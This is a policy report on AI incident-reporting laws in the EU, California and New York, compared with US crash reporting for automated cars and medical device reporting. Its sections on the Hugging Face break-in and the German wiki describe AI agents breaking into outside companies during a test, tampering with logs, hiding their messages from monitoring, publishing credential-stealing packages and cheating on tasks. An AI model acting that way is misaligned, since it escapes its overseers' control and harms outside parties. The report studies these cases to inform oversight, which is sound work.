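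Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own guidelines, so a developer would be unwise to ignore them. An honest error that lets a model into somebody else's computers therefore probably has to be reported, even if it causes little damage. It is unclear whether a near miss must be reported. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that a near miss counts if it reveals a materially higher risk from the model.

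### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's law is due to follow in January 2027. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with a higher threshold for harm (100 deaths or serious injuries, as the trade group CCIA noted). An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's but kept a shorter deadline, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

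In all three states, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
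- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no actual harm, so a near miss is reportable only if it involves deception. An error without deception that injures one person could be reportable if it involved a loss of control, but an ordinary wrong answer that injures someone probably would not be.

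The laws also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. So a television company that gives an agent access to its server has no duty to report what the agent does there, and neither does a testing firm such as Irregular.

According to LawAI, a report to California must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The list doesn't include the cause, which takes much of the effort in completing the forms described earlier. The developer can amend the report later but doesn't have to.

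Congress has passed no equivalent. McGregor sees H.R. 9333 as a possible route to federal incident collection, but the bill has not changed what any company must report. If Congress does create a duty at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can recognise it under SB 53, even if the federal reports don't go to California. Federal action could also weaken the state laws. KPMG warns that an executive order and the White House's policy framework may lead to challenges against some of them, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of these models.

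### California and the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in was a hard test for the California law because it resembles what many people imagine by "loss of control". Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already analyzed the definition in July. Because nobody was hurt, the break-in could fall only under the deception category, and only if it met every part of that category.

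The models appear to have deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, based on log tampering that METR and Redwood Research found after July. In July, the public could not tell whether the models had tried to hide anything.

**Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour?** It probably did, because OpenAI designed the test to measure the models' ability to hack on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

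Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to satisfy is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little.

Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the public evidence of deception was weaker then. The state might still give the same answer today, because reasonable people can disagree about catastrophic risk. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had been reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

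The law also may not have covered the main model. LawAI notes that no public data show whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A smaller model with the same abilities could have done the same damage, and its developer would not have had to report it to the state.

Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the definition is circular. A developer often can't know whether an event demonstrates increased risk until someone has investigated it, but the government is supposed to use the developer's report to decide what to investigate.

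The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta fell outside SB 53 too, according to Mission Local. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the break-in, so a company can be investigated over an incident it had no duty to report.

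### A wiki in Germany

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. They wrote about 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and outside researchers found it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment.

The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question" because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly.

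If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gave OpenAI five days to report it after finding out, so a report filed only after the public confirmation would have been very late. But nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and the code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without consequences. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed late or filed a report it didn't owe, because the Commission hasn't given the date or the legal basis.

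OpenAI's other incidents make the pattern harder to understand. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. This sounds worse than 18,000 posts on an abandoned website, but LawAI found that OpenAI had apparently not reported it to the AI Office. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain the pattern. This reading is charitable but plausible, since OpenAI did report the far more embarrassing break-in at Hugging Face.

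The threat of a fine may encourage fuller reports. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers if they supply incomplete information. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said of the wiki report that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take.

### Does the EU law reach a test at all?

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's events. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exclusion seems to apply, because the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the event began as a test. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to the exclusion, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory,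 and OpenAI believed its models were in a sealed environment.

LawAI argues the opposite. The break-in also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. The duty covers models that lead to an incident "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could bring the event within the act. OpenAI would then have to describe the internal model too, because a report that omitted the model mainly responsible would be of little use. LawAI adds that the act itself requires developers to test these models adversarially, and that switching off safeguards for such a test doesn't remove the duty to report. Some legal scholars go further, arguing that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though the Commission can't enforce this until the model launches.

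LawAI's reading suits the purpose of incident reporting better, because a regulator needs to know about a dangerous model whether or not customers can buy it yet. But the argument depends heavily on the fact that OpenAI happened to release Sol during the break-in. If OpenAI had released it a month later, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion. A company facing a fine could also fairly object that the Commission used guidelines to add cybersecurity breaches, which the legislators had left out of the definition.

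A formal case might settle some of this. The investigations that Stanciuc said were close could open in December. They would concern the agents that broke into Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission has not announced any such investigation, and even a finding against the companies could go to the EU's courts.

LawAI would extend the duty to models that a developer uses only internally, if they have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU. It concedes that the current act may not support this.

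### Failures that fall outside every law

The disputes over Hugging Face and the wiki concern unusually dramatic events. Most honest errors are not close to the line. On a plain reading, the laws would probably treat some of the other failures described so far like this:

| Failure | EU, Article 55 | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a television company's finished season | Not reportable if property means physical objects | Not reportable: nobody was injured |
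| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users | Reportable only if it seriously harmed someone's health | Almost certainly not reportable |
| Claude breaks into real companies during a test | Disputed | Not reportable |
| A developer accidentally trains a model on its written reasoning | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A faulty test makes a model look safer than it is | Not reportable | Not reportable |

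Leaving out the television season is reasonable. The loss hurt one company, but a state emergency office could do little about it, and a voluntary scheme or a public database could spread the lesson just as well.

The gap for training and testing errors is more serious, because a government that relies on a developer's safety tests would want to know if one of them was broken. California gets some information another way. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But LawAI notes that developers have to summarise only the assessments they choose to carry out.

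### How wide should the trigger be?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. A good reason for this limit is that too many trivial reports would overwhelm a small office and cost companies money.

Industry groups objected even to the narrow law. Before it passed, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said in a statement that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' operational burdens (quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable to the state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

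The case for a broader trigger is that governments need to hear about precursors. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company must report only after a mass casualty event, the government will learn little new from the report. The Hugging Face break-in was valuable as a warning because the damage was small.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things, because a definition can be broad and still be clear. SB 53's definition is both narrow and vague. A developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether the event demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, and Lekas's complaint about vagueness applies well to these judgments. LawAI would replace them with events that a developer can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. This would produce more reports and fewer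 disputes with lawyers over whether to file them.

One item on LawAI's list does look too broad. It would require a developer to report every time a model circumvents its controls, but models often exploit loopholes. METR, quoted by Arnold and Llerena, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A developer that reported each attempt would overwhelm the state with reports.

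Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report many events periodically and in aggregate, and at first send only a simple notice of a serious one. A workable rule might require prompt notice whenever a model affects somebody outside the company, and a quarterly count, with examples, of everything it tried inside the company. Companies would then report near misses to the state without filing a separate form for each.

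A wider trigger won't help if companies avoid looking for incidents. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. It also suggests that the EU reward companies for coming forward. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but American pilots get much stronger protection than this. More mildly, LawAI suggests that the AI Office treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. The Commission could do this through guidance, without a new law, though its planned investigations would make a promise of leniency less convincing.

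### What California did next

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. His order revived parts of a stricter safety bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It also called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face break-in.

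The recommendations came on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing throughout a model's development, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations go well beyond reporting, and the shutdown power will probably attract most of the opposition.

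In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because nobody was injured. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, which matters more for honest errors. The legislature can take up the bill in January 2027, so the current definition still applies.

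In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) focus on implementing the present law. They support its basic bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They advise deciding early which companies the rules apply to and how officials will triage reports, because these choices will shape the system for years. This advice becomes more pressing if legislators broaden the trigger for reporting, since the office would have many more reports to sort. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

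### What the public gets to see

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information, which the office must also send to the governor and the legislature. If the state's reading of the law is right and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in don't count, the first report may contain very little. That would not be evidence that 2026 was a safe year.

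The state may share individual reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it has no authority to share them with other developers that might be making the same mistake. LawAI notes that the law does not authorise the office to share the internal-use summaries at all.

The EU has shown the public even less. For the German wiki, the Commission confirmed only that a report existed. People know what happened there because outside researchers found the posts, and they know about the other incidents mainly from the companies and journalists. The AI Act does allow regulators to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed an agreement, so American officials could eventually learn something from reports filed in Brussels.

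Candid reporting requires some secrecy, and a report about an unrepaired flaw should stay confidential for a while, but neither reason justifies keeping the lesson secret. LawAI proposes that California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same problem and promptly publish urgent findings in anonymized form, much as NASA already does with reports from pilots.

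## What have mandatory reports about automated cars and medical AI shown?

The AI incident laws are too new to have produced many reports, but two older American reporting requirements have a track record. Companies have had to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and makers of medical devices had to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions long before those devices contained AI. The car reports have taught people more, mainly because a crash is easy to recognise. But some of the most serious car failures of 2026 involved no crash and became public in other ways.

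### Which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order. The order applies only to the companies it names, which include carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. It distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under certain conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

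Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore can't avoid a report because its software handed control back to the driver just before the impact. The deadline depends on the result:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
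|---|---|---|
| A death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the account. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault, whereas a developer in California has to judge whether a model's deception demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. A company that fails to report a crash can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

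NHTSA publishes the reports as files anyone can download. They include the maker and model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit, and a narrative. Companies can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the narrative. These are the fields an outsider would most want to work out why a crash happened.

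The 2025 amendment made reporting easier for companies. It introduced the five-day deadline for severe crashes and the $1,000 threshold for minor ones, and it usually requires only one report when several companies are involved in a crash. Companies no longer have to send updates that contain nothing new. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers the order's basic structure unchanged. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, was glad that the order survived but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about under-reporting.

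The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has announced a plan to turn it into a permanent rule, according to the legal news site Mondaq. For now, the agency is seeking three more years of approval to collect the information, "with modifications", according to its May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Why the crash counts mislead

NHTSA's page about the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, describes several defects in them. One crash can have several reports, because companies file updates and because two companies may have different information about it. The files include an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but it can be missing or wrong if a company mistyped the vehicle's number. Companies have also sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving.

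Companies vary widely in how reliably they detect crashes. A robotaxi has many sensors, and its operator usually learns of a crash quickly. A Level 2 car belongs to a private owner, and some makers hear about a crash only if the owner tells them and mentions that the system was on. Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One maker receives data automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on its customers and learns of 20. The first maker's cars would appear almost five times as dangerous, although both makers' cars are equally safe.

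In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of compliance with the order (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). An audit can catch a company that withholds or delays a report, but it can do little about a crash the company never heard of.

A larger problem is exposure, the amount of driving behind each count. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. Take two imaginary robotaxi firms:

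| | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 | 20 million | 2 |
| Firm B | 10 | 1 million | 10 |

Firm A has four times as many crashes on record, but Firm B's cars crash five times as often per mile. Comparing totals instead of rates can also make a single company seem to be getting less safe. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 270 million by the end of June 2026. If its crash rate had stayed the same, its total number of crashes would still have grown to about 2.7 times what it was.

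The count also includes crashes that the automated car did nothing to cause. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one of Waymo's reports from July 2026. A human driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. The report was compulsory because the cyclist went to hospital. Including such crashes is sensible because NHTSA then doesn't have to rely on each company's view of who was to blame. But a researcher has to read the narratives before treating the total as a count of software failures.

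In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding tried to work around the missing mileage by comparing about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matched by circumstances. Automated driving did better in most situations, but its crashes were about five times as likely to happen at dawn or dusk and twice as likely during turns. These differences give engineers useful leads to investigate. The dawn and dusk result could mean that the sensors work poorly in low light, or partly that the automated cars did more of their driving at those hours, but which explanation is right can't be determined from crash records alone.

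### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo knows and publishes its mileage, so it can calculate a crash rate. In its latest analysis, covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers produced this figure. They count Waymo's crashes from the reports it files under NHTSA's order and divide by its driverless miles. For human drivers, they use police crash records and traffic estimates from the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also add an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. An earlier version of the study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

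The adjustment for unreported human crashes doesn't explain the result, although it seems the easiest place for a company to bias the comparison in its own favor. Suppose the human rate is 3 injury crashes per million miles before the adjustment and 4 after it. A rate 82% below 4 is 0.72, which is still 76% below 3. The company would also find it hard to hide crashes, because police, passengers and injured people could expose a missing report, and leaving one out would be illegal.

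I would be more careful about applying the figure to other outcomes, such as deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over this distance, which is too few to show how Waymo compares on fatal crashes.

 

The figure also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as a car speeding through a construction site without hitting anything.

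### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars did exactly that in 2026, and a recall report records most of what followed. American law requires a company that finds a safety defect to file such a report, which includes a dated history. For robotaxis, a "recall" is usually a software update, because Waymo owns all the cars and can change them remotely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this sequence:

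1. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, six times in all.
2. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.
3. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.
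4. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.
5. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. It covered 3,871 vehicles.
6. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.
7. It filed the recall report on 2 July.

The April repairs dealt with closures that Waymo could have known about in advance. In May the cars had to interpret cones on the road ahead. According to the report, they failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. The box for the cause is blank, so outsiders can't tell how often each explanation applied. The new software addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

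The problem came back in the autumn, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo changed its software again on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes and another for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

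The June repair did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. There were 13 entries on three days in the spring and at least 11 in about six weeks of autumn. The July recall report does not give the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they met in each period, which are needed to compare these numbers.

NHTSA's crash order probably played no part in this, because it requires reports only of collisions and the July recall report mentions none. The public knows the dates because of the recall law, which applies to a defect whether or not it has hurt anyone. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one unoccupied car drove into floodwater, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

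The crash order works much better when a car hits somebody. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the compulsory report on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened an investigation that day into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time. The child had only minor injuries, so the crash might have drawn much less attention without the order.

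### School buses and a wrong answer

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA learned of this from the press, and its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists a single media report as evidence. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before. It was right to consider mileage, since one sighting is stronger evidence of other incidents when the fleet is large and few people are watching.

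Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some began to classify themselves as blocking the bus, so the feature made them move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that Waymo had corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and knew of no collisions.

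Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the repair was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of an inadequate repair than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair and nearly a year had passed since. Even if the repair had halved the rate of incidents, most of them could still have happened after it.

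At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, which the agency describes as preliminary. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

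The wrong answer was an operator error unrelated to the August software. The incident was a near miss, so the crash order did not require a report. Investigators know about it because the bus had cameras and the school district kept complaining. They would still need to find out what the assistant could see, how long the assistant had to answer, and why one person's "No" was enough to override a car that had already stopped.

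### Medical devices that don't break

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or warns of a patient's decline. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The FDA has collected these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

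This duty is broader on paper than the one for cars because it includes near misses. But how much it covers depends heavily on the word "malfunction", which the rules define as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If an infusion pump stops, a nurse can see that it has malfunctioned. But a program for reading mammograms that finds 90% of cancers, as its maker promised, would miss one in ten while meeting its specification. A patient whose cancer it misses may have a serious injury, but she will probably learn of it months later, and her doctors may never connect the delayed diagnosis with the software.

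Software can also become less accurate when a hospital starts to treat different patients or buys a new scanner. People can detect this decline only by comparing many results over time, and a report about one event and one patient has no obvious place to record that comparison.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in this system from 2010 to 2023. That averages little more than one report per device, but a handful of products, including a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for nearly all of the reports. Many reports also lacked basic information about the event. Babic and colleagues concluded that the database is inadequate for judging whether AI devices are safe, partly because it has no good way to record problems such as a change in the patients.

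A device with no reports could be very safe, hardly used, or wrong in ways that nobody notices. As with cars, the number of reports would mean more if the FDA also published how often doctors used each device.

Handley and colleagues (2024) read the narratives in 429 reports about AI devices and found that 108 were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 did not contain enough information to tell. Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied the narratives of 266 events and found that problems with the device's input data, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of them. A developer can act on that finding, for example by making the software reject an image it can't read reliably.

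Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of about 950 AI medical devices had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, which suggests that better testing before sale could have caught some of these errors.

### What the car reports do better

| | Automated cars | Medical AI |
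|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash | Suspected harm from the device, or a dangerous malfunction |
| Usual deadline for the maker | 5 days if severe, otherwise monthly | 30 days |
| Near misses | Not covered by the crash order | Covered if the device malfunctioned |
| Exposure | Not collected, though Waymo publishes its mileage | Not collected |

What triggers a report probably makes the greatest difference. A company can recognise a crash without understanding its cause, but a manufacturer has to suspect its device before it files anything with the FDA. People outside the company also witness crashes and illegal manoeuvres around school buses, while a wrong reading on a hospital screen is often seen by only one person, who takes it to be correct.

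Manufacturers can also learn more about failures when they own the product. Waymo owns its cars, knows which software each one runs, and can search the whole fleet for a fault. The maker of a diagnostic program usually depends on a hospital to tell it what happened to the patient. Makers of Level 2 cars similarly depend on private owners for information, and NHTSA's warnings about the Level 2 data would apply almost word for word to MAUDE.

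Neither system records operator error well. The crash files record whether the automation was on, but only the narrative might explain what the human was doing, and the company may have redacted it. The FDA's rules include user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, but the report usually comes from a manufacturer that did not witness the event. Lyell and colleagues classed only 7% of their events as problems with how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to involve harm as the others. This may be partly because people rarely report misuse that hurt nobody.

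These files may not show when a doctor accepts a wrong answer from the software or rejects a right one. To learn from these errors, an investigator would need a record of what the software displayed, what the doctor decided, and how long the doctor took. In the Austin case, investigators had at least the question the car sent and the assistant's answer, which is more than most reports about medical AI contain.

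## How can one tell whether a reporting system works?

Suppose an AI company's staff file 100 incident reports one year and 200 the next. The count alone can't show whether the company's systems failed more often or its staff became more willing to report failures, which would be an improvement. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, ten of 34 hospital administrators mentioned that their own data were hard to interpret for reasons like this.

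A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because people may have become used to a problem, grown tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it (Macrae, 2015, *The problem with incident reporting*).

Regulators use data from England's national reporting system to assess hospitals. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) studied that system and found that hospitals that encouraged reporting had more reports than those that punished it. A regulator that treats a high count as a warning sign will therefore tend to single out hospitals that encourage reporting.

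If reports rise from 100 one year to 200 the next, a company can't interpret the increase without knowing what share of its failures staff reported. If the share rose from 20% to 40%, there were about 500 failures in both years and staff only became more candid. If the share stayed at 20%, failures doubled from 500 to 1,000.

### Six measures of success

| Measure | What it can show | Data needed |
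|---|---|---|
| Share of real events captured | Whether a rise in reports comes from more failures or more candour | An independent count of events, for example from logs |
| Completeness | Whether investigators have enough to start with | A list of essential facts, and which of them the reporter could have known |
| Time to report | Whether a warning arrives early enough to help others | Dates of the event, its detection and the report |
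| Agreement between labellers | Whether counts by category mean anything | Two people's independent labels for the same reports |
| Share of reports that lead to a change | Whether anyone acts on reports | A record of each change, and proof that it is in place |
| Recurrence of the same failure | Whether the change worked | A known cause, and the amount of use before and after the change |

Only the share of events that get reported can directly show whether a rise in reports comes from more failures or more candour, but it is also the hardest to measure. The other measures can give hints. If staff have become more candid, for example, the extra reports should mostly describe near misses and minor harm, because serious failures were already harder to hide. Reports should also arrive sooner.

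The time to report an incident includes the delay in noticing it and the delay in disclosing it, which have different remedies. Anthropic took months to notice its January 2026 test incident but disclosed it within weeks of finding it. Better monitoring could have shortened the total by months, while a stricter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference.

Companies can also manipulate most of these measures. A company could raise the share of reports that lead to a change by discouraging reports about problems that are hard to fix. It could lower its recurrence figure by giving a repeat failure a different label. So someone outside the company has to check at least some of the underlying records.

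### Estimating missed events from two lists

Nobody has a complete list of AI failures to compare reports with. But the size of the overlap between two incomplete lists gives an estimate of how many failures are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one list holds 120 incidents, another holds 80, and 24 are on both. The longer list contains 24 of the shorter list's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 120 / 0.3 = 400 in total. As a formula:

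total ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

Together, the lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents. That is 44% of the estimated total, so about 224 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 24 matches. A standard margin-of-error formula gives a range of about 280 to 500 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Two databases that rely on the same news coverage violate this assumption. Say there are 400 failures, newspapers cover 100 of them, and both databases draw only on newspapers. Each database lists 60 of those 100, and 36 are on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which counts only the failures that newspapers covered and leaves out the other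 300.

Popchanovska and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository all draw on public news reports. An estimate of the total number of AI incidents based on any two of them would therefore probably be much too low.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If someone comparing the lists failed to recognise 6 of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 400 to 533. Differences in definition also raise it, because a near miss that only one database accepts can never be on both lists, which makes the overlap look too small.

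The method works better with lists from people who learn about failures in different ways. For instance, a company could compare customer complaints with an audit of its agents' logs. Even then, an error that no customer noticed and that looks normal in the logs would go undetected.

### Checking hospital reports against patient records

Hospitals have something closer to a complete list of incidents, because staff keep notes on every patient. Researchers can read a sample of the notes, identify patients who were harmed, and check whether anyone reported the harm. This is slow and expensive, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, but it is probably the best test of a reporting system that any industry has carried out repeatedly.

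In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues examined 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then reviewed the 448 admissions with at least one sign and a sample of the rest. A second doctor repeated 90 of these reviews and agreed with the first in 90% of cases.

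The notes and the hospital's reporting system together contained 324 incidents, including some that could have caused harm but didn't. Staff had reported 54 of them, or 17%. Patients were harmed in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up only six of these, about 5%. The hospital sent a high number of reports to the national system, so it was not unusually secretive.

The review found 303 incidents, staff reported 54, and 33 were on both lists, so the two-list method gives an estimate of about 496 in total. That is probably too high, because staff reported none of the 44 infections or 85 unplanned readmissions that the doctors found, and both are relatively easy to see in a patient's notes. The calculation is fairer if it covers only the types of incident that the hospital always expected staff to report. For these, the review found 118 incidents and staff reported 54, with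 33 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 193, compared with 139 known. Even a careful review of the notes seems to have missed some incidents, although all those it is known to have missed were minor.

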